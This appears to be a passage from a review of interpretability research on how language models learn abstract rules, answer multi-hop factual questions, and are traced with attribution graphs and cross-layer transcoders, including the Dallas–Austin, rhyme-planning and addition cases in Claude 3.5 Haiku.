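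Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, followed the three kinds of head as the number of examples increased. With one example, accuracy was 17%, but it rose to 88% when Wessel patched in the heads' activations from prompts with ten examples. With no examples, patching raised accuracy from 1% to 56%, and injecting a function vector raised it as high as 86%, provided the retrieval heads were intact. A prompt with no examples gives the model no rule to infer, so these last experiments mainly test whether it can apply a rule supplied from elsewhere. They still support the proposed order, since the function vector could largely replace the induction stage but depended on retrieval.

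### Networks trained on varied and unvaried data

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked what makes such variables form. They trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules, with one complete example in each prompt. Most of the networks were 12-layer transformers with the same design as the smallest GPT-2.

To test for a variable, they swapped the roles inside the network. They averaged the activations at the third item separately over 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. On new prompts, they subtracted the average for the actual rule and added the average for the other one. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gave the answer that fits the other rule. Since the same change is applied to every prompt, a high flip rate means the network represents the rule in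 much the same way whatever the tokens are.

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens, two rules | 0% |
| 100 tokens, two rules | 5% |
| 100 tokens, ten rules | 95% |
| 500 or more tokens, two rules | Close to 100% |

These rates were measured when each network first became accurate. With 50 tokens, there are only 4,900 possible complete examples (50 × 49 ordered pairs, times two rules), so a network might learn many of them individually. With 500 tokens, there are 499,000, and a general rule becomes the easier solution.

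A second experiment varied how well a token predicted its role. In the fully biased version, half the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B. If "dog" is always an A, the network can identify the rule as ABA by seeing "dog" in third place, without comparing it with the first item. The flip rate fell from 98% without bias to nearly zero with full bias, although accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed close to perfect. We therefore can't tell from accuracy on such prompts whether a network uses a variable.

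Li and Webb also reversed the tokens' roles at test time. Networks trained with full bias on 100 tokens then failed, as one would expect if they had learned which tokens go with which role. Networks with larger vocabularies still did well, presumably because the rule was easier to learn than thousands of separate associations.

The shortcut was sometimes temporary. With 50 tokens, the flip rate of a 12-layer network rose only after about 6.5 times as much training as it needed to become accurate. Small networks that learn modular addition can show a similar delay. A much smaller two-layer network had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it was accurate, perhaps because it lacked the capacity for the shortcut.

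The design of the transformer mattered less than the data. Yang and colleagues had suggested that two of its features might encourage variables, namely the way attention compares tokens and the separation between what a head matches and what it copies. Li and Webb replaced or removed these features in separate networks, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. It was 100% in plain MLPs, which have no attention, though these took about twice as long to train. On a binding task modelled on Feng and Steinhardt's, both transformers and MLPs reached 100%. Full role bias lowered the rate to 44% on this task.

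However, a high flip rate is fairly easy to achieve. With two rules, the network needs to store only one yes-or-no fact, and any network that computes this fact consistently and uses it could pass the test. In the MLPs, the intervention also changed the hidden vector for the whole prompt, because an MLP has no separate vector for the third item. The result shows that these networks represent the rule independently of the tokens, which is one mark of a symbol, but it doesn't show that they compute with the rule as Llama does.

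### The same task without induction or retrieval heads

The small transformers solved the task differently from Llama. They developed three symbol abstraction heads in the first layer, but Li and Webb did not find the symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, the networks seem to apply the rule by rotating parts of the residual stream.

In a simplified version, the last position stores the two items of the incomplete example in two slots, (p, q), and the output always reads the second slot. Under ABB the answer is q, so the network can leave the slots alone. Under ABA it needs p, so it rotates the vector by 90 degrees:

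(p, q) → (−q, p)

Now the output reads p. In the real network, each slot is a many-dimensional subspace, and the rotation happens gradually over several layers.

Part of the evidence comes from probes. Li and Webb trained a probe on ABA prompts to tell which of two tokens was the answer, tested it on ABB prompts, and then did the reverse. In the first five layers, the probes always followed the role they had been trained on, so they were always wrong under the other rule. This changed over the next two layers, after which the probes were always right. The result fits a rotation, but Li and Webb didn't intervene on the rotation itself, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the symbol abstraction heads.

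This makes it harder to argue that networks develop the same symbolic architecture whenever they learn abstract rules. Only the first stage appeared in both cases. The rest could depend on the task, since a network that sees a single example has nothing to combine across examples. Li and Webb suspect that the other heads appear only when the rules are more varied and it is less certain which one applies, but they haven't tested this. It is unknown how the MLPs apply the rule, but they have no attention heads, so they can't be using Llama's circuit.

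### From identity rules to other reasoning

One objection is that the ABA and ABB rules are too simple to reveal much about reasoning in general. The model only has to detect that two tokens are identical and copy one of them, whereas a proof or a plan involves many relations and steps.

Yang and colleagues respond that the task is simple but a standard test of abstraction. They also extended the analysis to two other tasks, one using letter strings with relations such as "the next letter in the alphabet" and the other using verbal analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. The same three stages appeared in both. On the identity task, they found all three kinds of head in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models they tested. The GPT-2 models, which did poorly on the task, had no clear symbol abstraction heads.

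This broadens the result only to a limited extent. Mediation scores for identity rules and letter strings had moderate to high correlations, so many of the same heads were probably involved. For verbal analogies, the correlations were low or negative, including between synonyms and antonyms, which suggests that different heads were involved. The last stage must also differ, because in an analogy such as "hot is to cold as rich is to", the answer "poor" isn't in the prompt, so no head can simply copy it. Some of the order of the stages is unavoidable, because any model that learns a relation from examples has to identify the relation before it can apply it.

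McCoy and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and short computer programs. They replaced GPT-OSS-20b's internal vectors for the varying parts of each problem with fitted tensor products, and its accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks. The best fit used roles specific to the task, such as "second letter in the list called x". This is good evidence that role structure extends beyond identity rules. It doesn't show that the model uses the same heads or the same three stages, because the method describes the vectors, not how the model produces them.

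Yang and colleagues leave open whether language models carry out symbolic processes exactly or only approximate them. Griffiths and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, argue that symbols describe the problems a network has learned to solve, while the network's processes only approximate the symbolic solution. They also point out that known circuits are often brittle. One well-studied circuit completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", but breaks when the syntax changes slightly.

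## Looking for the middle answer in multi-step questions

In the experiments with abstract rules, the prompt contained everything the model needed. Some factual questions are a harder test of step-by-step computation, because the model has to recall one fact from its weights and use it to recall another. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model could identify the performer as John Lennon and then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call each look-up a hop. Lennon, the answer to the first hop, is the bridge entity, like Texas in the question about Dallas.

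If a model takes the two hops in order within a single pass, Lennon should appear in its activations before Yoko Ono. Replacing Lennon with another performer in those activations should also change the answer to that performer's spouse. Neither has to happen if the model has memorised a direct link from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono, or if the words of the question activate many associated names at once and later layers select the best match.

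The two names should also appear at different positions. The subject token, "Imagine", is the earliest position where the model has processed the whole description of Lennon. The model makes its prediction at the last token, "is", so the final answer has to be present there.

### Reading the middle layers

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes a vector x from an earlier layer and converts it into next-token probabilities, as the model normally does only with its final vector:

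softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(x))

LayerNorm rescales the vector, the matrix W_U turns it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "John" gets a high probability at the subject token in layer 15, that suggests the model has identified Lennon. But the method gives probabilities for single tokens, and many other names begin with "John". It also assumes that layer 15 represents Lennon in the format the model uses for its output, which may not be true.

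*Patchscopes* (2024) describes a more general method that includes the logit lens as a special case. Most studies of two-hop questions use a version with a second prompt, which lists three names, each with a short description, and ends with a placeholder. The researcher replaces the placeholder's vector at some layer with a vector copied from the question, and the model continues the text. If it writes "John Lennon" and describes a musician, the researcher concludes that the copied vector represented Lennon. The method can recover full names and often works on earlier layers than the logit lens does. However, the copied vector passes through more layers in the second prompt, and these might finish a look-up that the model had only begun when it processed the question.

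As with a probe, a researcher may be able to read information from a vector that the model doesn't use. A model might represent Lennon at "Imagine" because his name often follows the title, yet get Yoko Ono from a memorised link between her and the song. Only an intervention on the bridge, here the representation of Lennon, can show whether the model uses it to reach the answer.

### Separate evidence for each hop

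Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of this kind in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, using 45,595 prompts and three LLaMA-2 models. To test the first hop, they changed the description in a prompt, for example from the singer of "Thriller" to the singer of "Superstition", and used the logit lens to check whether the new middle answer, Stevie Wonder, became more likely at the end of the description. At the best layer, the new middle answer became more likely on 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance.

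For the second hop, they nudged the vector in the direction that made Stevie Wonder more likely. They then checked whether the model's predictions for "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions moved closer on 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, where chance would again give 50%. Unlike the evidence for the first hop, the evidence for the second did not grow with model size.

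In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on up to 46% of prompts, well above the 25% expected by chance. But two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed on about 45% of prompts, so the combined result adds little evidence that the two hops belong to one process. Results also varied widely between kinds of question. Up to 23% of the 52 kinds showed strong evidence for both hops, including questions about the national anthem of a particular president's country.

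### Running out of layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used Patchscopes to find out where each hop takes place in six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. They compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it knew both facts separately. These are the results for LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers:

| | Bridge readable at subject token | Average first layer | Answer readable at last token | Average first layer |
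|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| Wrong answers | 46% | 11.9 | 40% | 17.2 |

In all six models, the bridge became readable before the answer, on average, when the model answered correctly. It was also readable in 41% to 78% of the cases where a model answered wrongly, so many errors seem to arise after the first hop. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes identifies the bridge too late, after the layers that store the second fact have run. The timing only partly supports this, because the bridge appeared later for wrong answers than for correct ones in four models but slightly earlier in the other two.

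They tested the idea by back-patching: taking a vector from a later layer, running the same prompt again, and inserting the vector at an earlier layer in the same position. The model can then use the layers between the two again. Depending on the model and the token, back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers. In LLaMA 3 8B, it corrected 39% at the subject token and 47% at the last token.

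These figures are the most that back-patching could achieve with a perfect choice of layers. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and Biran and colleagues counted an answer as repaired if any pair worked. The successful pairs did follow a pattern, though. At the last token of LLaMA 2 13B, for instance, most were patches from upper layers to lower ones, as the explanation predicts. But running some layers twice also gives the model more computation, which might help even if the second fact isn't stored in the early layers.

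In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) offer a more detailed explanation of the errors, based on four stages they found in single-hop prompts such as "Mozart's mother is". At "Mozart", MLP neurons add information about him, and attention heads then extract attributes that include both his parents. At "mother" and at the last token, later MLP neurons combine these attributes with the relation, and attention heads and MLP neurons then promote "Maria". In Llama-2-7B, knowledge about the person is mostly in layers 7 to 20, and knowledge that combines the person with a relation is mostly in layers 20 to 31.

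To complete "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the model must go through these stages again for Maria. But it has no access to later words when it processes "mother", so its vectors there are the same as in the shorter prompt, and the upper layers already promote "Maria" as the answer. In the cases that go wrong, the last token copies this information around layer 28. The few remaining layers raise the score of the right answer, Leopold, but the copied information raises the score of "Maria" more.

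The errors fit this account. In 568 questions about people, Yu and colleagues compared the right answer with the two most likely confusions. The right answer ranked highest in 52.3% of cases, the bridge in 42.4%, and the answer that skips the first relation (Mozart's own spouse, Constanze) in 5.3%. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that three newer models, with one to two billion parameters, also typically err by answering with the bridge. They might give "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country, for example. These models gave nearly all the single facts in 20 two-hop questions correctly but answered only about half of the questions themselves correctly.

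### Shortcuts

A model can answer a multi-step question correctly without working out the middle answer, so a right answer is weaker evidence of that step than a wrong answer that names the middle answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the United States from her name alone, without working out the year, because the two often occur in the same texts.

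To prevent this, they removed every question whose first and last entities appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They also removed questions that a model could answer with part of the prompt missing, and names that give away the bridge, such as the University of Washington. The results below cover only questions where the model knew both facts and had to answer without writing out its reasoning:

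| Type of bridge | Questions in the dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low mainly because 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge. On a similar set of questions without precautions against shortcuts, the compared models scored about three times as high on average, so shortcuts can account for much of the apparent success in less careful tests. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, its overall score rose to 92.8%, which means it could usually combine the facts once the bridge was in the text.

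The difference between countries and years is harder to explain. Yang, Kassner and colleagues suggest that training texts may combine facts about countries more often, but they haven't tested this. A further search of the web for documents containing both entities hardly changed the results for countries, so memorised pairs are an unlikely explanation. In a separate test on Mistral 7B, Patchscopes also found the bridge more often when it was a country. This suggests the model often identifies the country, although the researchers didn't change the country to see whether the answer changed too.

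OLMo 7B, a small model whose entire training text is public, allowed better control over the training data. There were 110 cases where the model answered both single-fact questions correctly at some point and the two end entities never appeared in the same training sequence. It answered the two-hop question correctly at some stage in only 13 of these cases. In 12 of the 13, it first did so after it had learned both single facts, as we would expect if it was combining them.

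The ability also seems to take a lot of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a simple task about birth years, it began to emerge only in the largest training runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Even in those runs, most of the advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

### Newly learned facts

Another way to rule out shortcuts is to teach a model invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 sets of characters, the training also included two-hop questions with answers, to teach the models to combine such facts. For another 243 sets, the models were trained only on the single facts and had to answer the two-hop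 questions without help.

All four models learned the single facts and usually gave the right two-hop answer when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, their accuracy was no better than chance, and in the two models where the researchers could measure answer probabilities, the right answer was no more probable than the answer to another question chosen at random.

The order in which the model stores the facts can't fully explain this failure. If each fact were equally likely to end up in any layer, the first would come before the second about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts in lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, but this didn't help. Extra training that rewarded the model for making the bridge readable at layer 10 didn't help either, although it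 didn't make the bridge readable on new questions.

However, models could combine two invented facts to some extent if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Success with a shared document is weak evidence of reasoning in steps, because a model that sees Russ and Showing in one document can learn to link them directly. Putting both facts in the prompt makes the task more like the binding tasks, since the model doesn't have to retrieve the facts from its weights.

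The third exception is the most informative. After learning an invented fact, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name the real creator of that language when asked about the person. Across 17 sets of invented facts, its accuracy averaged about 20% on these two-hop questions and 65% on questions about the real second facts alone. Nothing in the training data linked the fictional person to the creator, so the model must have combined the two facts.

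### When the second fact was never part of a chain

A small network trained from scratch suggests why the third exception worked. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, gave an eight-layer transformer 40,000 invented facts, each linking two of 2,000 entities. They also trained it on 273,600 two-hop questions built from 95% of these facts, while the other 5% only ever appeared alone. After the network had learned all the facts, they tested it on new combinations. The last column gives its accuracy after a change to the design, explained below:

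| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | Perfect | 100% |
| Only seen alone | Used in two-hop training | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Used in two-hop training | Only seen alone | Near chance | 97% |
| Only seen alone | Only seen alone | Near chance | 84% |

The standard network could use a new first fact but not a new second one, which matches the results of Balesni and colleagues quite well. Their invented second facts had never been part of a chain for the characters they tested, but facts about real programming languages had probably been part of many chains in the original training data.

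The logit lens showed the bridge clearly by layer 5 at the position of the first relation, and after layer 5 the answer became more readable at the position of the second relation. To test whether the network used the bridge, Zhang and colleagues replaced its layer-5 vector with the vector for the same entity from an unrelated fact. If the bridge were Lennon, for example, they might take his vector from a fact about a different song. They also replaced the vector for the second relation, to make sure the answer wasn't already stored there.

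Early in training, the network usually failed after such a swap. Later, swaps changed the answer less and less often, and accuracy on new two-hop questions rose at about the same time. Replacing the vector with noise lowered accuracy. So the network had learned to represent an entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it, and the second hop depended on that representation. This is strong evidence that the network works in ordered steps. The representation also meets one of the standards for a symbol, because the entity keeps its identity in different combinations.

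The failures also have a plausible explanation. When the network learns the single fact that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono, its lower layers can look up the answer, and its upper layers only have to turn it into output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive a representation of Lennon and have to look up his spouse, which they never learned to do for facts that appeared alone in training. Training only the upper layers on these facts, with internal vectors instead of words as input, greatly improved accuracy without any new two-hop examples.

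In the looped network, the lower four and upper four layers share weights, so a fact the network learns in one half is also available in the other. The bridge entity's vector at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with its vector at layer 1, compared with almost zero in the standard network. *DiscoLoop* (2026) also traces the remaining errors of a looped transformer to how it represents the bridge. Adjusting that representation, without further training, nearly closed the gap on facts the network had never combined.

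Balesni and colleagues had suggested a similar mismatch in large models. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to output "Hay", but the next hop requires Hay as an input. If the two formats differ, finding the bridge early isn't enough to complete the next hop. The mismatch could also explain some of back-patching's success, if lower layers can use a vector that upper layers can't.

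### Answers that appear before the bridge

The evidence so far mostly comes from questions with two hops. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops in Llama 3 8B and an older model, GPT-J. They looked at questions where the model knew every single fact and also gave the right final answer, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity became readable. The averages are:

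| Model | Hops | Questions | First bridge at subject token | Final answer at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

For four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer was readable at the last token in an earlier layer than the first bridge was readable at the subject token. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. It is a problem for the idea of ordered steps because an answer in layer 4 can't have come from a bridge that isn't there until layer 5.

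The averages for two-hop questions show no inversion, which may be why earlier studies missed it. But among individual questions in Llama 3 8B where both entities were readable, the answer came first in 37% of the two-hop cases, 46% of the three-hop cases and 70% of the four-hop cases. The four-hop figure is based on 116 questions and has a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 77%.

Liu and colleagues explain the inversion with what they call probabilistic recall and extraction. In the early layers, the MLPs bring up many facts that are related to the words so far. This happens at every token, so the last token, which follows the whole question, can bring up likely final answers before the model has worked out the earlier hops. Attention heads in deeper layers then extract the most relevant candidate. The probability of an answer is a sum over the different paths to it:

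P(answer | question) = Σ P(path | question) · P(answer | path, question)

One path to the answer goes through the hops in order, and another retrieves the answer directly. On this view, studies of two-hop questions found ordered steps because the ordered path is usually the most likely one for those questions. A model makes a mistake when its early layers retrieve too little about the later hops, or when its deeper layers do not select the right candidate.

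To test whether early recall affects the output, the researchers ran each question normally but replaced one activation with its value from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, doing this in the early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than doing it at the subject token, and the effect grew with the number of hops. But in Llama 3 8B, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject token.

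The two main pieces of evidence therefore come from different models. Llama 3 8B shows the inversion on average, but the early activity at its last tokens has little effect on the answer. GPT-J does show that effect, but on its 42 four-hop questions the final answer appeared about four layers after the first bridge. The early answers in Llama could be a side effect of reading the question, and the model may reach its actual answer through the bridge.

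Patchscopes also isn't very reliable for finding the earliest layer where an answer appears. Liu and colleagues use a setup from Biran and colleagues that inserts each vector at every layer of the second prompt and generates three continuations each time, which makes about 96 attempts per vector in a 32-layer model. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of producing the right name by accident, at least one would succeed 62% of the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that vectors from early layers can produce random common names, such as countries and cities. When they discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question, the gap between Llama's average layers for the answer and the first bridge on four-hop questions shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 (5.76 for the answer and 5.93 for the bridge). A stronger check would be to search for the same answers in activations from unrelated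 questions.

### Ordered steps or parallel recall

The small network of Zhang and colleagues is the clearest example of steps happening in order, because the middle answer, or bridge, appears first and the final answer depends on it. In large models, the best evidence that the bridge matters comes from questions whose first fact is invented, since a fictional person is connected to the creator of a programming language only through the language. That result doesn't show which layers carry out the two hops.

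Several other findings fit either account. In two-hop questions, the bridge may become readable before the answer because the model needs it first, or because it is more closely associated with the subject and so easier to recall. When the model answers with the bridge, the second hop may have come too late, or the model may have recalled both names and picked the wrong one. Back-patching could give the second hop more time, as Biran and colleagues think, or strengthen the early recall of the answer, as Liu and colleagues suggest. The high scores on questions with a country as the bridge rule out a simple memorised pair, but they don't show when the model identified the country.

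Only the inversion in Llama and the effect of the last tokens in GPT-J favour parallel recall over ordered steps, and neither study shows both in the same place. A model might also combine the two processes, recalling likely answers early and using the bridge to choose among them. Changing the first bridge in a four-hop question could help to distinguish ordered steps from parallel recall. If the model takes the steps in order, every later entity, including the answer, should change with the bridge, but an answer recalled directly should stay the same.

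## Tracing the steps of an answer in a production model

The studies of multi-step questions looked for entities that the researchers had chosen in advance, such as John Lennon. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt, so it can include intermediate results that nobody thought to look for. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build these graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

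### Building an attribution graph

Sparse autoencoders find features in a layer's activations, but it is hard to follow how those features affect the next layer, because each feature usually spans many neurons and every neuron applies its own activation function. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda explored an alternative, the transcoder, in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024). A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output. It has many more units than the MLP, but only a few are active at a time. Researchers can then put the transcoder in place of the MLP and follow the connections between its features. Because a transcoder imitates the layer's computation rather than describing its activations, it may produce the right output in a different way from the original MLP.

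Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} · a_k

where a_k lists the activations of the features that read from layer k, and W_{k→ℓ} holds the vectors they write to layer ℓ. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The researchers also put their best transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model in place of that model's MLPs. The most likely next token then matched the original in only half of the test cases, which left out the easiest predictions.

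To explain a particular answer, they therefore correct the replacement for that prompt. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, and they hold the attention patterns and the scaling in LayerNorm at their original values. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the model. It is also much simpler to analyse, because the input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

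a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} is the total weight of all the routes from s to t that don't pass through another feature.

Suppose a "say Austin" feature, which raises the score of "Austin", receives an input of 3 from a "Texas" feature, 1 from "say a capital", 0.5 from "Dallas" and 0.5 from an error term. "Texas" then supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin". If "Dallas" supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" has a strength of 80% × 60% = 48%, and the direct path from "Dallas" has a strength of 10%. A node's total influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output.

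Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and connections with the least influence, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. They then sort the remaining features by hand into groups, such as all the features related to Texas, because features are often narrower than the concepts of interest. For example, Haiku completed twelve prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all of them. The grouping takes a lot of work and depends on the researcher's judgement. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate some of it.

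Holding the attention patterns fixed is a more serious limitation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that an attention head picked out this word because it followed "Aunt", which is how an induction head works. Attribution graphs would probably reveal just as little about binding IDs or the heads that handle abstract rules. Neuronpedia, a website with interpretability tools, now has a tracer for the small model Qwen3-1.7B that also shows why attention features attend where they do.

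### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues began with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score of the right answer.

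The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. To inhibit a group of features, they set them to a negative multiple of their normal activations. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced the "Texas" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" reduced "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

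To test the middle step more directly, the researchers repeated the analysis on a prompt about Oakland and found a matching group of "California" features. When they inhibited "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes required larger activations. For a large model, this is stronger evidence of ordered steps than most of the two-hop studies provide, because the experiments show on the same prompt that changing "Dallas" changes "Texas" and that changing "Texas" changes the answer.

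The evidence still has some gaps. The inhibited features take negative values, which they never do in normal use. The method of intervention also guarantees some of the effects on other features, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the effects on the model's answer. The "California" features might also carry some information about Sacramento, which the researchers could check by inserting them into a question about the state's largest city.

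The graph also has direct positive connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku uses this shortcut and the two-step path at the same time. The "Dallas" features were still active when "California" replaced "Texas", but the shortcut wasn't strong enough to keep the answer at "Austin". The swap used artificial activations, so it's hard to say how much each path normally contributes.

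### Planning a rhyme

In another case the steps extend over several tokens. When asked for a rhyming couplet that starts "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. It therefore did not write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

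Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line that ended in "habit". In 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For instance, the model originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, the researchers also tried changing the planned word at each token in turn, but this affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

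The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped promote "like" through features that are active before comparisons, and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed this part of the line to suit "habit". The order of the steps is unusually clear here because the model has candidate words by the end of the pass at the line break and uses them in later passes as it writes the line.

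Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the transcoder lacks features for the planned words in the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan.

### Adding two numbers

Some answers come from several chains at once. When Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", one chain estimates the sum and ends in a feature for sums near 92. Another works out the last digit, with a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 activating a feature for sums that end in 5. The two chains combine to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But this interpretation isn't exact, because suppressing the final 9 gave 91, while adding 6 to 6 would have given 92.

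The intermediate step is necessary for a mathematical reason. Before the activation function, the input to a feature is a constant plus one part that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. If s(x, y) is this input, then

s(1, 4) + s(2, 3) = s(1, 3) + s(2, 4)

If a feature adds a contribution from each digit and responds when the total is positive, it can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two digits. It would have to respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made of the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also be positive, and the feature would respond to a wrong sum. The network first needs features for particular combinations of digits, which a later layer can combine.

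These cases are among the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their best graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

### A transcoder that skips a step

A transcoder is unfaithful if it produces the right output through different steps than the model uses. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this unfaithfulness with a network small enough to check by hand.

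The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, which gives the answer:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and f = ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0. In the same way, g = 1 and h = 0. The answer is i = ReLU(1 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 1, which means true. If we change d to 1, then g and h are both ReLU(−1) = 0, and i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, which means false. The researchers set these weights themselves, so they know that the network takes two steps.

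They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features did all the work. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the final answer as well as the first layer's output. For the input above, a feature like this would be enough:

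ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

It equals 1 for that input and 0 for the other 15, because changing any of the four values lowers the sum by 2. The other four features cover inputs for which at least one XOR is false.

An attribution graph built from this transcoder would show the inputs leading directly to the answer. But in the real network, the answer depends on e, f, g and h, and the network produces no answer without the second-layer neuron. The researchers also trained per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, and these kept both steps.

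The sparsity penalty encourages the skipping. For each active feature, the penalty depends on the length of a single vector, formed by concatenating the vectors the feature writes to all the layers. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is √2, about 1.41. Two separate features, each writing one of those vectors, would have a total length of 2. The penalty is therefore smaller when an early feature also writes to a later layer than when a second feature activates there. A similar reduction in the penalty causes feature absorption in autoencoders.

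There are signs of the same bias in real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders with matched training had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence on the answer came from features in the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder. With per-layer transcoders, the influence was spread fairly evenly across the layers.

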